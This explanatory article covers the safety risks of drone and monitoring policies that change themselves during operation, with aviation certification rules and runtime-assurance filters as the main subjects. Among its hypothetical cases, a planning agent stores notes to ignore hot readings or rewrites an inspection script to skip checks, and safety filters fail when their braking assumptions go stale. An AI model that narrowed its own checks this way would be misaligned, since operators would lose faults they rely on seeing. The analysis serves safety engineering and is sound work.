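# Safety and reliability risks of self-modifying policies in drone swarms and infrastructure monitoring

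## What it means for a drone or a monitoring system to change its own policy

Electricity and pipeline companies use drones to look for damage on equipment that is slow or dangerous for people to reach, and armed forces are testing groups of drones that divide a task among themselves. Engineers usually write or train the software that steers these drones, test it and install it before take-off. A self-modifying policy, by contrast, is a decision rule that the system itself changes during operation, based on what it encounters. This could let a drone adapt to a damaged rotor or a first snowfall without waiting for engineers to update its software, but it would then be operating under a rule that nobody has tested.

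A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions based on what it senses. On an inspection drone, the inputs include camera images, wind, battery charge and the positions of nearby drones, and the outputs are motor commands, camera angles and reports of suspected faults. Researchers write the policy as π_θ, where π is the mapping from inputs to actions and θ (theta) is the set of stored values that determine that mapping. θ may be three numbers in a simple controller, or thousands or millions of connection strengths, called weights, in a neural network. It makes sense for θ to include anything stored that changes how the system responds to the same input, including written notes and program code.

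The *update rule*, U, is the procedure that turns experience into a changed policy:

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), data)

Here t counts updates, not seconds, and the data may be sensor readings, the results of past actions, messages from other drones or an operator's corrections. Engineers test π_θ(0) before deployment, but after t updates the drone runs π_θ(t). The test results apply to the updated policy only to the extent that the engineers know something about U and the data it will receive, and most of those data do not exist yet at the time of testing. A *frozen policy*, which does not change between approved releases, can also encounter untested conditions, but it is still the same policy that passed the tests.

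A *swarm* is a group of drones or robots that coordinate mainly through local communication and local decisions. In an exercise on Salisbury Plain in England, for example, Lance Corporal Kai Smith described drones that flew to a location and then used swarming software to break the sector down (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). *Infrastructure monitoring* means watching physical assets such as power lines and pipelines for faults, using inspection drones, fixed sensors or both. A monitoring policy may not move anything; it can take in a stream of temperatures and have raising an alarm as its only action.

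### Fifty drones on a transmission line

A hypothetical utility flies 50 inspection drones along a transmission line, each carrying an ordinary camera and a thermal one. The drones divide the route among themselves and keep clear of the conductors and one another. They all run the same learned policy and share updates to it, so one drone's experience can change how the other 49 behave. In the control room, a second learned model analyzes the thermal images and flags overheating joints, because a joint with poor contact has higher electrical resistance and heats up before it fails.

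The utility has two policies that might change, one for flying the drones and one for reporting faults. A bad change to the flight policy can make a drone hit a conductor, which people will notice. If the reporting policy changes for the worse, a hot joint may go unreported, which may be harder to notice.

Because the drones share what they learn, after a month all 50 run the same untested policy, whereas drones that learned alone would each have a slightly different untested one. A mistake in the shared policy becomes a common-cause failure, in which several units fail at once for the same reason.

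### Four kinds of change

The most modest kind of change leaves the structure of a controller alone and tunes its gains. Many drones steer with a PID controller, which computes a correction u from the present error e, the error accumulated so far, and the rate at which the error is changing:

u = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt

The three K's are the gains. Engineers set fixed gains for an ordinary PID controller, but an adaptive controller changes them in flight, for instance when ice makes an aircraft respond sluggishly. Each drone adjusts its own gains, often within seconds, and there is seldom a reason to share the new values, since a neighbouring drone may have no ice. Engineers can also specify in advance the range in which each gain must stay.

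Online learning goes further by changing the weights of a neural network while the system is operating. A typical step is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t), data), where L measures the network's error on recent data, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If the fleet's image network was not trained on images of snow-covered insulators, it could learn on the drone that encountered one, the drones could exchange new weights in flight, or a computer on the ground could do the training overnight. *Federated learning* is a common way to pool the results. Each machine trains its own copy on its own data and sends only the changed weights to a server, which averages them. With 50 equal contributions, the new policy is θ(t+1) = (θ_1 + … + θ_50)/50. Unlike a gain, a single weight usually has no physical meaning, so nobody can set a sensible range for it by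 looking at it.

The third kind concerns *agents*, here meaning programs that use a large language model to plan a job and call other software to carry it out. The model's weights can stay fixed while the agent adds to a memory that it consults before the next job. After a few false alarms caused by sunlight, the utility's planning agent might store a note to disregard hot readings at one tower in the afternoon. The same thermal image would then lead to a different action, so the policy has changed, but checking the weights would not reveal it. The note may be stored in one drone's log, sent to neighbouring drones in flight as text, or added to the planner's memory on the ground. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026), a survey of machines that would redesign themselves in service, describes memory updating as comparatively feasible. It also lists unsolved problems, including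 how to reconcile inconsistent experiences and how to keep outdated memories from misleading later decisions.

Last, a system may rewrite its code, its tools or its goals. The planning agent could edit the inspection script to leave out a second thermal pass, or replace "inspect every joint" with "inspect the joints most likely to be hot". This would most naturally happen on the ground, where there is spare computing power, and the drones would receive the finished script. In principle, one drone could also do it alone or pass the script on in flight. Feng and colleagues see goal drift and unsafe task generation as the main obstacles to letting a machine set its own tasks, and they rate changes to the model's design as the least mature part of the field. They add that no existing system combines all the elements they describe.

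Their survey separates *adaptive* systems, which adjust behaviour within a given design, from *self-evolving* ones, which alter the design. Tuned gains and learned weights would mostly count as adaptive, while laboratory work on software agents mainly concerns self-evolving systems. The distinction helps in judging how much an engineer can bound in advance. It is less useful to the utility's safety manager, who in either case has aircraft flying with something other than what passed the test, so "self-modifying" covers all four kinds here.

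Replanning is not a policy change. A drone that finds a crane beside the line and flies around it has changed its route, but its original policy, π_θ(0), already contained the response to obstacles. To distinguish the two, we can imagine giving the drone today the same orders, starting state and sensor readings that it had in its acceptance test. If it issues the same commands, or the same distribution of commands when the policy is partly random, its policy has not changed, even if its flying looks new. If the commands differ, θ has changed. Vendors use "adapt" for both cases, so it is hard to tell from their announcements which one they mean.

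### What flew in 2026

Hivemind, the piloting software of the American company Shield AI, has the strongest claim to be in service. Shield AI's product description, *Hivemind*, dates the software's first combat mission to 2018 and quotes a Ukrainian operator of the company's V-BAT drone. The 2026 demonstrations all focused on responding to changes in flight. In March, Shield AI (2026) reported that the software had rerouted a Hornet, an interceptor built by the European firm Destinus, around geofenced areas that changed while it was in the air. A later flight in Oklahoma combined several Hornets with a V-BAT acting as a radio relay. Hivemind held the formation together and responded to new mission instructions, according to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. By June, Shield AI (2026) was advertising "in-flight adaptation", though "within operator-defined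 parameters".

All of that is consistent with replanning, and the company has since addressed retraining directly. In an August description of how customers improve their models, Shield AI (2026) wrote, "The model does not retrain itself during the mission." Selected data go back to what it calls an AI Factory, which refines and evaluates candidate models before any reach the field. The company says the same workflow applies to infrastructure inspection. This is the company's description of its own process, not an audit.

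In an earlier project, an aircraft's policy changed from sortie to sortie, but people made the changes on the ground. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the engineer Chris Graham describes the company's work on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software flew in mock dogfights. The team trained its agents by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour over many trials, and ran millions of simulated fights a day. It then tested them in simulation, on real aircraft hardware and finally in supervised flight. When pilots complained that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, the engineers added a limit on closing speed to the training, and precision and safety improved in later tests.

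The BAE Systems ALMA drone is harder to classify. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that in January 2026 an ALMA flew over a Swedish range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other objects it had found, and dropped an explosive. People had set the parameters and started the system, and a pilot stood by. Scaleout, a small Uppsala University spin-off, supplied the onboard AI.

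A month later the company published an engineering account of an arctic strike demonstration, Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The airframe in this account is the Airolit S1, not ALMA, so it may describe a different flight. A neural network detects vehicles, a weighted formula scores them, and a PID loop running 30 to 50 times a second steers the drone towards the highest-scoring one. When the target drops out of view, the drone heads for its last recorded position. The recorded position is a form of memory, but a fixed rule takes it as an input, just as it takes a camera frame.

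Scaleout describes a system that learns on the ground. Each unit's ground station trains on the data its drones bring in, the stations pool their changes by federated learning, and the platform can send updated models to a whole swarm "without manual intervention". The company does not list retraining among the functions it says it tested in the Arctic. "Without manual intervention" may mean only that software installs a model a person has approved, in which case each drone has a frozen policy between releases. If nobody approves the model, the drones and ground stations together are changing their own policy, although no single drone is changing its own.

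Scaleout claims more in its brochure *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026), which says that a drone that loses its signal mid-mission "continues learning" and that its updates merge automatically once it reconnects. That would be online learning in flight followed by sharing, the second kind of change in full. The company's website, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, also says Scaleout enables drones "to learn and operate" in the Arctic, but the capabilities it lists for the ALMA demonstration are target recognition, prioritisation and flight without an outside link. Neither document reports measurements of a model before and after a flight. Defence Blog stretches the claim further with the headline *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, but the article describes a partnership that aims to retrain models in the field. On this evidence, Scaleout offers in-flight learning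 as a feature, though there is no public sign that the ALMA drone used it.

Scout AI, a Californian start-up, demonstrated a system closer to the agents described above. Its Fury system turned a commander's stated objective into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones, and Scout AI (2026) stressed that it did so "without scripted control". According to Jacobs in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models with around 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones. One of the drones destroyed an unarmed truck. A system can act without a script and still not modify its own policy, and the only retraining Jacobs reports is the adaptation of general-purpose models to military work before deployment. Agents of this design could easily carry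 notes from one mission to the next, but whether Fury's do is an open question. The company expected to need at least another year of development.

The fourth case is the British swarm of eight quadcopters that a consortium under Applied Intuition UK flew near Usk in Wales for the Ministry of Defence on 28 April 2026, with one safety pilot per drone (Janes, *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass*, 2026). Izvestia.kiev.ua, relaying The Telegraph, reports that the programme has made more than 200 test flights and that a human operator authorised the simulated strike. Applied Intuition describes a test bed on which the ministry can "trial, refine and accelerate" swarming behaviours in simulation and live flight, which sounds like engineers changing the policy between trials. Neither the company nor Janes mentions the drones learning in flight, but most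 of the programme is classified, so this is only weak evidence that they don't. At the separate Salisbury Plain exercise, soldiers did the training manually by feeding in image after image of battlefield objects, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026).

Of these makers, only Shield AI rules out learning during a mission, and none has documented a flight in which a drone learned. Evidence of how self-modifying policies behave therefore has to come from adaptive flight control, laboratory robots, software agents and simulations, and it is debatable how far those results apply to a fleet like the utility's.

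### Four views on what to allow

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what the utility should do. Some would freeze the policy between approved releases, as aviation rules have so far favoured. Others would let it change in flight under *runtime assurance*, in which a simpler, verified component monitors the learning one and overrides it when a safety limit is near. A third group would allow learning but require every change to pass a defined check before it takes effect, which is called a *gated update* and is much as Shield AI describes its factory. Still others think a frozen policy is more dangerous, because snow, new equipment and deliberate camouflage make an unchanging model less accurate over time, which is known as *drift*.

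## The case for fixing the policy before deployment

People who would freeze the policy argue that an update can undermine the evidence from earlier safety tests. Suppose the utility's engineers fly the inspection drones for a year without a collision. That record is evidence about one version of the software, π_θ(0), in the weather and over the kinds of line that the drones encountered. Engineers call the version the *configuration*, and they call the stated conditions for which they designed and tested it the *operational design domain*. After an update, the drones run a new configuration, and the year's record supports it only if somebody can explain why the change left the tested behaviour intact.

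Engineers usually give such an explanation in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a self-modifying policy, they would have to make this argument about every policy the update rule could produce, rather than about one frozen version. The problem concerns what the operator knows, so it would remain even if most updates were improvements.

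SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, are jointly writing the aviation standard for machine learning. Their committee's presentation to American regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A model that alters itself after qualification does not clearly fit either category.

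### Sixty-eight years of flying

The argument has a numerical side. Assume that failures occur independently, at a constant average rate of λ per flight hour. The probability of flying T hours without a failure is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, engineers need enough failure-free hours that a fleet failing at rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of completing them:

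e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of 10^-7 per hour, that is about 3 × 10^7 hours. Fifty drones flying day and night accumulate about 438,000 hours a year, so they would need 68 years. If each flew four hours a day, they would need about 410 years. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 × 10^7 hours, or 108 years of flying day and night.

| Failure rate to rule out, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 50 drones flying nonstop |
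|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 3.6 weeks |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 8 months |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 68 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 6,800 years |

The last three rates come from the guidance for large aeroplanes, which limits a "major" failure to 10^-5 per flight hour, a "hazardous" one to 10^-7 and a "catastrophic" one to 10^-9. A small drone over open country may not need to meet the stricter limits, but a fleet working above roads and beside live conductors needs some limit, and the same formula applies whichever limit is chosen.

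If the shared policy changes every week, the fleet flies 8,400 hours between updates. A week without failures rules out only rates above about 3.6 × 10^-4 per hour, because a fleet failing at that rate would average three failures a week and still have a 5% chance of having none. Each update restarts the count. After five years without failures, a fleet with a frozen policy would have ruled out rates above 1.4 × 10^-6 per hour, while a fleet with weekly updates would have evidence only from its latest week. If each drone learned alone, each policy would have only 168 flight hours between updates, enough to rule out rates above one failure every 56 hours.

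Even these figures are optimistic, because 50 drones flying in the same snowstorm do not count as 50 independent tests, and a summer of flying is weak evidence of the failure rate in winter.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing conventional software to such levels of reliability takes far too long. They also examined two alternatives. Extrapolating from the record of faults found and fixed also requires too much testing. Running several separately written programs together helps greatly if they fail independently, but no feasible experiment could establish that independence at such low failure rates.

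Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If we start by treating all values of λ as equally likely and then see t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so a clean week, taken alone, supports only even odds of a second clean week with the same policy. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that experience with similar systems and good engineering practice could justify more confidence, though not enough to reach the highest levels.

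These results are difficult to use as an argument for freezing the policy, because they were about software that did not rewrite itself. No maker will test a frozen drone for 68 years, so at 10^-7 failures per hour, testing alone fails for both kinds of policy. A frozen policy has a larger advantage at modest levels of reliability, where a fleet could collect the evidence within months if the policy stayed the same for that long.

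When a gain moves by 1% within a range that engineers have analysed, most of the old evidence should carry over, so the count need not return to zero after every change. But for a neural network, it is hard to say how much of the old evidence to discount. If each weekly update independently has a 1% chance of introducing a serious defect, the chance of at least one such update within a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or 41%. At 0.1% per update it falls to 5%, which the utility might accept. But showing that the chance per update is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 updates without a defect, or 57 years at one a week. Engineers could run the updates much faster in simulation, though they would need to know whether the simulator reproduces the situations in which updates go wrong.

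Failures of the model that reports hot joints are better counted per joint than per hour. To show that the model misses fewer than one hot joint in 1,000, the utility needs images of about 3,000 joints known from some other measurement to be hot, and the model must flag them all. The utility can then run a changed model on the same images overnight. It can't retest a flight policy on stored data this way, because a drone that steers differently will see different things. The number of test cases needed is therefore less of an obstacle for monitoring than for flying, as long as the stored images still resemble the line and the engineers haven't tuned the model to pass on those particular images.

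### What aviation relies on besides test hours

Nobody has demonstrated the reliability of airliner software by testing alone, so regulators rely heavily on how engineers built it. People write the requirements, others design software that their colleagues can read, and reviewers trace each part of the source code back to a requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the underlying assumption that the designer can explain every aspect of the design. Machine learning already makes that assumption harder to satisfy. As SAE International and EUROCAE point out, people can't directly understand the design of a complex trained model or trace its low-level structure back to its intended function in the aircraft.

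EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed a partial substitute called *learning assurance*, set out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The developer defines the operational design domain and collects data that cover it, then shows that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected and that the trained model works on data not used in training. Reviewers need a finished data set and a finished model to check this work. If a drone learned in flight, its training data would depend on where it happened to fly, and the model would change before anyone checked whether those data were complete or correctly labelled.

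In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. The agency counts configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use, as part of the assurance of an AI system, and warns that such systems may be sensitive to model updates. This is a better argument for freezing the policy than the test hours. If reviewers gain much of their confidence from inspecting the training process, further training without review removes that confidence, even where the test results would still have applied.

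Changing a policy after deployment also complicates accountability. Aviation rules depend on a designer who takes responsibility for the design, and the FAA insists that an AI system cannot be accountable for anything. It distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays under the designer's direct control, from *learning* AI, which adapts in the environment where it operates. A designer can still accept responsibility for whatever an update rule produces, as a manufacturer does for other things it cannot fully foresee, but this means accepting responsibility for policies the designer has never seen.

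### What civil regulators accept so far

The committee's standard, which will appear as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. Its first version would apply only to models that developers train on labelled examples (*supervised learning*) before deployment and that do not adapt afterwards. SAE International and EUROCAE say that excluding online learning limits risk.

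The draft standard also limits how much can depend on the model. Aviation engineers assign software a development assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). The standard would go no higher than C, so a maker could not use it where a hazard assessment calls for level A or B. Level C corresponds to the 10^-5 row in the table above, and a fleet of 50 could complete the flying for that row in eight months with an unchanged policy. Regulators would not necessarily accept those eight months as sufficient evidence, because an assurance level prescribes how rigorously engineers must work and is not a measured failure rate.

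ED-324 is not finished, so nobody can certify anything to it yet. A first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and at that point the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The working group plans a study of reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027. None of the documents on its list has learning during operation as its stated subject.

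Issue 02 of the concept paper similarly covers models "frozen" at the time of approval and leaves out online learning. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept no component at levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels, it will accept only level D. Designers can sometimes assign a component a lower level because an independent one backs it up, but EASA rules out such reductions inside the machine-learning part of a system. The agency attributes these limits to a lack of operating experience and of mature methods for showing compliance, and it intends to revisit them. The European position is therefore provisional and is not a finding that safe online learning is impossible.

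Issue 02 also left reinforcement learning for later. EASA (2026) has since addressed it in Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. Developers can train a policy by reinforcement learning and still freeze it before deployment, as Shield AI did with its X-62A agents, so guidance on reinforcement learning does not necessarily permit learning in flight. In its announcement, EASA also extends the guidance to "advanced automation", including operations with no person present, but does not mention learning during operation. If the full proposal also omits it, EASA is prepared to discuss aircraft that act without a person before aircraft that change their own policies.

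EASA's formal rulemaking is at an earlier stage. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025 and sets detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses when AVweb reported in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA's description of the first proposal's purpose includes no route to approval for systems that keep learning.

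The FAA leaves more room for learning systems. Its roadmap calls for separate methods of assurance for learned and learning systems, which implies that the agency might eventually approve the latter. The roadmap also gives a precedent for learned systems. Collision-avoidance software for airliners used to follow logic that engineers designed scenario by scenario, but the newest standard uses weighted risk models that developers produced by machine learning. The agency is warier of learning systems, and Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes its concern that they may adapt in ways that end up "weakening their original safety profile".

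Small inspection drones generally fly under lighter rules than certified aircraft, so the utility may never have to meet these standards. Its control-room model isn't part of an aircraft, although one of the worked examples in Issue 02 is similar, a system that finds damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images during aircraft maintenance. A utility that wanted to freeze its models could still use the method voluntarily.

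### What the Pentagon requires after a change

Armed U.S. military drones come under a different rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases against incoming attacks.

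A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of the original review. The military services must also test "any changes" they make after the initial operational test and monitor for changes in design or environment that call for more testing. These testing duties also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which do not need the senior review.

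This is close to the argument for freezing the policy, though it does not ban self-modification outright. Read literally, "any changes" would include a weight that a drone alters in flight, and no test team could examine the new value before the drone acted on it. A new senior review is required only if officials judge that the algorithm now differs substantially. They can judge that for a new release, but could hardly do so for thousands of small updates during a mission. A developer might ask them to approve the update rule and its limits, so that later changes stayed within the approved scope, but the officials would then need evidence about the rule itself.

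The triggers also include changes outside the weapon, so a frozen policy can need fresh approval because an adversary has changed tactics. The Department of Defense directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a purely observational swarm or the utility's fleet.

### When the conditions change and the policy does not

That last trigger leads to the main objection to freezing, which is that a frozen policy becomes outdated as operating conditions drift. The original tests covered a configuration within an operational design domain, and engineers can keep only the configuration fixed. If the real conditions no longer match the tested ones, the old test hours become less relevant, much as they do after an update.

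Supporters of freezing reply that an operator can update a policy without letting it update itself. The operator monitors the data for drift, stops using the policy where conditions have left the tested domain, and installs a new release once engineers have trained and tested it. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage drift after deployment, so a frozen system is already expected to include monitoring. On this view, a drone that learns during its first snowfall is operating under an untested policy as well as in untested conditions.

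The reply works best where the operator can wait. If the utility grounds its drones until the next release, people may have to inspect the line on foot or from a helicopter, and the comparison should include the risk to them. A military unit facing a new kind of camouflage may have no safe way to pause. The case for freezing therefore depends partly on how long a release takes, and neither the arithmetic nor the aviation standards determine what delay is acceptable.

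A certified release is also a new configuration and, on the strictest reading, also begins with no flight hours. But while it is still on the ground, engineers can compare it with the previous version, repeat the earlier tests, investigate each difference and decline to release it. That work takes time, and shortening it to release updates every week would bring back much of the original problem. Regulators could save some of the time by approving a defined set of changes in advance, but they would still need a check that each update belongs to that set.

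## The case for letting the policy change within enforced limits

Even when a set of changes is approved in advance, someone still has to check every update. Supporters of runtime assurance would check every command instead. In their best-known example, the commands being checked come from a human pilot, who takes the place of the unpredictable policy.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn above the Arizona desert, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a system the US Air Force had begun fitting in 2014, detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce its method. The engineers behind Auto GCAS could not verify the pilot or predict what he would do, but they only had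 to work out when the aircraft was about to get too close to the ground to recover, and what to do then.

The argument for self-modifying policies has the same form. A separate, frozen *safety filter* checks each of the policy's commands against the drone's position and speed, and changes any that could lead to a crash. If engineers can prove that the filter keeps the drone safe for every possible command, the proof covers every possible policy, including those the update rule has yet to produce. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the verification. The avionics maker Collins Aerospace accepts in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) that a learned component may "still contain surprises", as long as the architecture stops them from affecting safety.

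This would partly solve the problem of test hours. The utility's weekly updates would no longer restart the count, because the fleet's flight hours would be evidence about the filter, which would stay the same all year.

### Which states are safe

The proof needs an exact definition of "safe". Engineers first list the conditions that must always hold, such as keeping 3 m from any obstacle, and write each one as φ_i(x) ≥ 0, where x is the drone's state, meaning its position, its speed and whatever else affects its motion. The states that meet every condition form the *constraint set*. Being in that set is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet. The *safe set*, C_S, is a smaller set that the vehicle never has to leave once it is inside, given a suitable controller and the brakes it really has:

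x(t₀) ∈ C_S implies x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

For an inspection drone flying straight at a tower, the edge of the safe set is a stopping distance. With speed v, braking a, a delay τ before the brakes take effect and a margin m, the drone needs

D = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

A drone flying toward a tower at 10 m/s, with a 0.2 s delay and 5 m/s² of braking, travels 2 m before it starts to brake and another 10 m before it stops. With a 3 m margin, the safety filter must act by the time the drone is 15 m from the tower, whatever caused the policy to steer toward it.

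If a damaged rotor cuts the braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs 2 + 16.7 + 3 = 21.7 m, and a filter that still intervenes at 15 m acts too late. The drone covers 2 m during the delay, brakes over the remaining 13 m and hits the tower at about 4.7 m/s. The 3 m margin would have covered a smaller loss, since a drone braking at 3.85 m/s² can stop just before the tower. The proof was valid, but it assumed stronger braking than the damaged drone has. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid once the real system deviates significantly from it.

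Damage and ice are among the main reasons for letting a policy adapt, but the policy may learn to fly the damaged drone well while the fixed filter keeps using an outdated braking figure. Engineers could design the filter for the worst braking they consider plausible. This makes little difference at inspection speeds, since the required distance at 2 m/s only rises from 3.8 m to 4.1 m, but a drone in transit at 10 m/s would have to start braking almost 7 m earlier on every flight. Alternatively, the filter could estimate the drone's braking during flight, but then part of the filter is adapting too, and someone has to verify the estimator.

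### Monitor, switch and fallback

The *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s, enforces a safe set by switching between two controllers. The learned policy computes a command, and a monitor checks whether the *fallback controller*, a simple verified program that might only brake and hover, could still save the drone if this command ran for one more cycle. If so, the switch passes the command on unchanged; otherwise, it gives control to the fallback controller. Once the drone is well inside the safe set again, the monitor can return control to the policy. At ten cycles a second, a drone flying at 10 m/s travels 1 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch at 16 m to be sure of braking by 15 m.

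The standards body ASTM International has published a version of this design for uncrewed aircraft as F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It adds a fourth verified component, an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor relies on them. It also distinguishes the *predefined bounds*, which the aircraft must never cross, from a *trigger threshold* inside them, at which the monitor acts. In the example, the bound is 3 m from the tower, and at 10 m/s the threshold is 15 m from it. If the drone crosses the bound despite the fallback, the whole system has failed.

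ASTM defines the region in which the architecture protects an aircraft as

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_RF is the set of conditions that one fallback (a "recovery function") can handle, and each D_M is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. A drone is protected only where the two overlap. If it loses a rotor, for example, it needs both a monitor that detects the loss and a fallback for landing without that rotor. ASTM requires designers to ensure that the system operates only inside this region. The filter therefore has something like its own operational design domain, and drift can carry the drone out of it.

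The practice also covers poorly set thresholds. A threshold that is too cautious causes false alarms, and one without a buffer can cause chattering, where the drone switches rapidly back and forth between the policy and the fallback. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed main function.

The clause on upgrades is the most relevant to a policy that changes. ASTM says the 2021 edition of the practice, which it lists as active, allows upgrades after initial certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. One appendix covers a neural network that adapts the flight controls of an uncrewed aircraft. Following the practice does not in itself amount to approval. A separate safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop the monitor, switch and fallback, and an aviation authority still has to accept the result.

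### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, engineers often call a filter that operates during training a *shield*. Without one, a policy normally learns to avoid towers by colliding with them, at least in simulation. With a shield, engineers determine beforehand which actions are safe in each state, and either offer the policy only those or replace an unsafe choice before the drone carries it out. For a drone 16 m from a tower at 10 m/s, the shield would exclude "hold speed" and "accelerate". Hobbs and colleagues describe shielding as one of two general approaches to safe reinforcement learning. The other changes the objective so that the policy learns to choose lower-risk actions, but that offers no protection until the policy has learned to do so.

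A drone that learns in service also needs a rule for what to learn when the shield overrides its command. If it records that it commanded full speed towards a tower and no collision followed, the policy may come to treat flying at towers as harmless. Engineers can record the command that the drone actually carried out, or penalise each override, but both remedies belong to the update rule, which is outside the verified part of the system. The shield would still prevent collisions, though it might have to intervene increasingly often.

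### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch leaves the policy alone until the last moment and then removes it completely. A *control barrier function* restricts it gradually. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, and require that

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks with h and reaches zero at the edge, so a drone that starts inside stays inside. With α(h) = γh, for instance, h cannot drop below h(0)·e^(−γt).

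The filter then picks the safe command nearest to the one that the policy produced:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over the available commands u, subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

The policy's command is u_des. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) models motion as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, which is linear in the command u. The condition is therefore also linear in u, so the problem is small enough for an onboard computer to solve at every control cycle.

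Suppose the policy commands a speed v towards the tower, d metres away. With h = d − 3, dh/dt is −v, and choosing α(h) = γh with γ = 0.5 turns the condition into v ≤ 0.5(d − 3). The drone may fly at 10 m/s when it is 23 m away, at 5 m/s from 13 m and at 1 m/s from 5 m. At 13 m, the filter reduces a command of 8 m/s to 5 m/s and leaves a command of 4 m/s unchanged. Ignoring the delay, following this limit down from 10 m/s takes up to 5 m/s² of braking, exactly what the healthy drone has. The barrier is gentler than the switch, but it depends on the same braking figure. With only 3 m/s² available, γ would have to fall to 0.3 and the drone would have to start slowing at 36 m.

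### From one drone to fifty

In a swarm of 50 drones, each drone has to avoid others that are also moving and may be running changing policies. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, warns that conventional runtime assurance may fail to protect devices that work together.

The natural extension is a limit for each pair of drones. Hobbs and colleagues use two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 m of each other:

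√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0

The subscripts stand for the leader and the wingman. Fifty drones form 1,225 such pairs, although each drone only needs to track its neighbours. A harder problem is that one drone's safe set now depends on another drone's condition. Two healthy drones approaching head-on at 10 m/s each need 12 m to stop, so with a 3 m gap their filters must act when the drones are 27 m apart. If one can brake at only 3 m/s², the distance rises to 33.7 m, and the healthy drone gets this information only if the damaged one reports it.

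ASTM wrote F3269 with a single runtime assurance system in mind, but the practice also covers several systems as long as they do not compete to control the same output. Fifty drones meet that condition because each drone's filter commands only that drone's motors, but the drones can still collide with one another.

Limits can also conflict. For example, a drone hovering between a live conductor and another drone might have to stay 3 m from each. If a gust pushes the other drone to within 5 m of the conductor, no position between them satisfies both limits, and the filter's minimisation may have no solution. Engineers have to decide beforehand which limit to relax, or space the drones so widely that the conflict can't arise. ASTM requires an arbitrator within an aircraft to choose when several monitors recommend different responses. The drones also need a shared rule for conflicts between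 aircraft, and it has to work even if their radio link fails.

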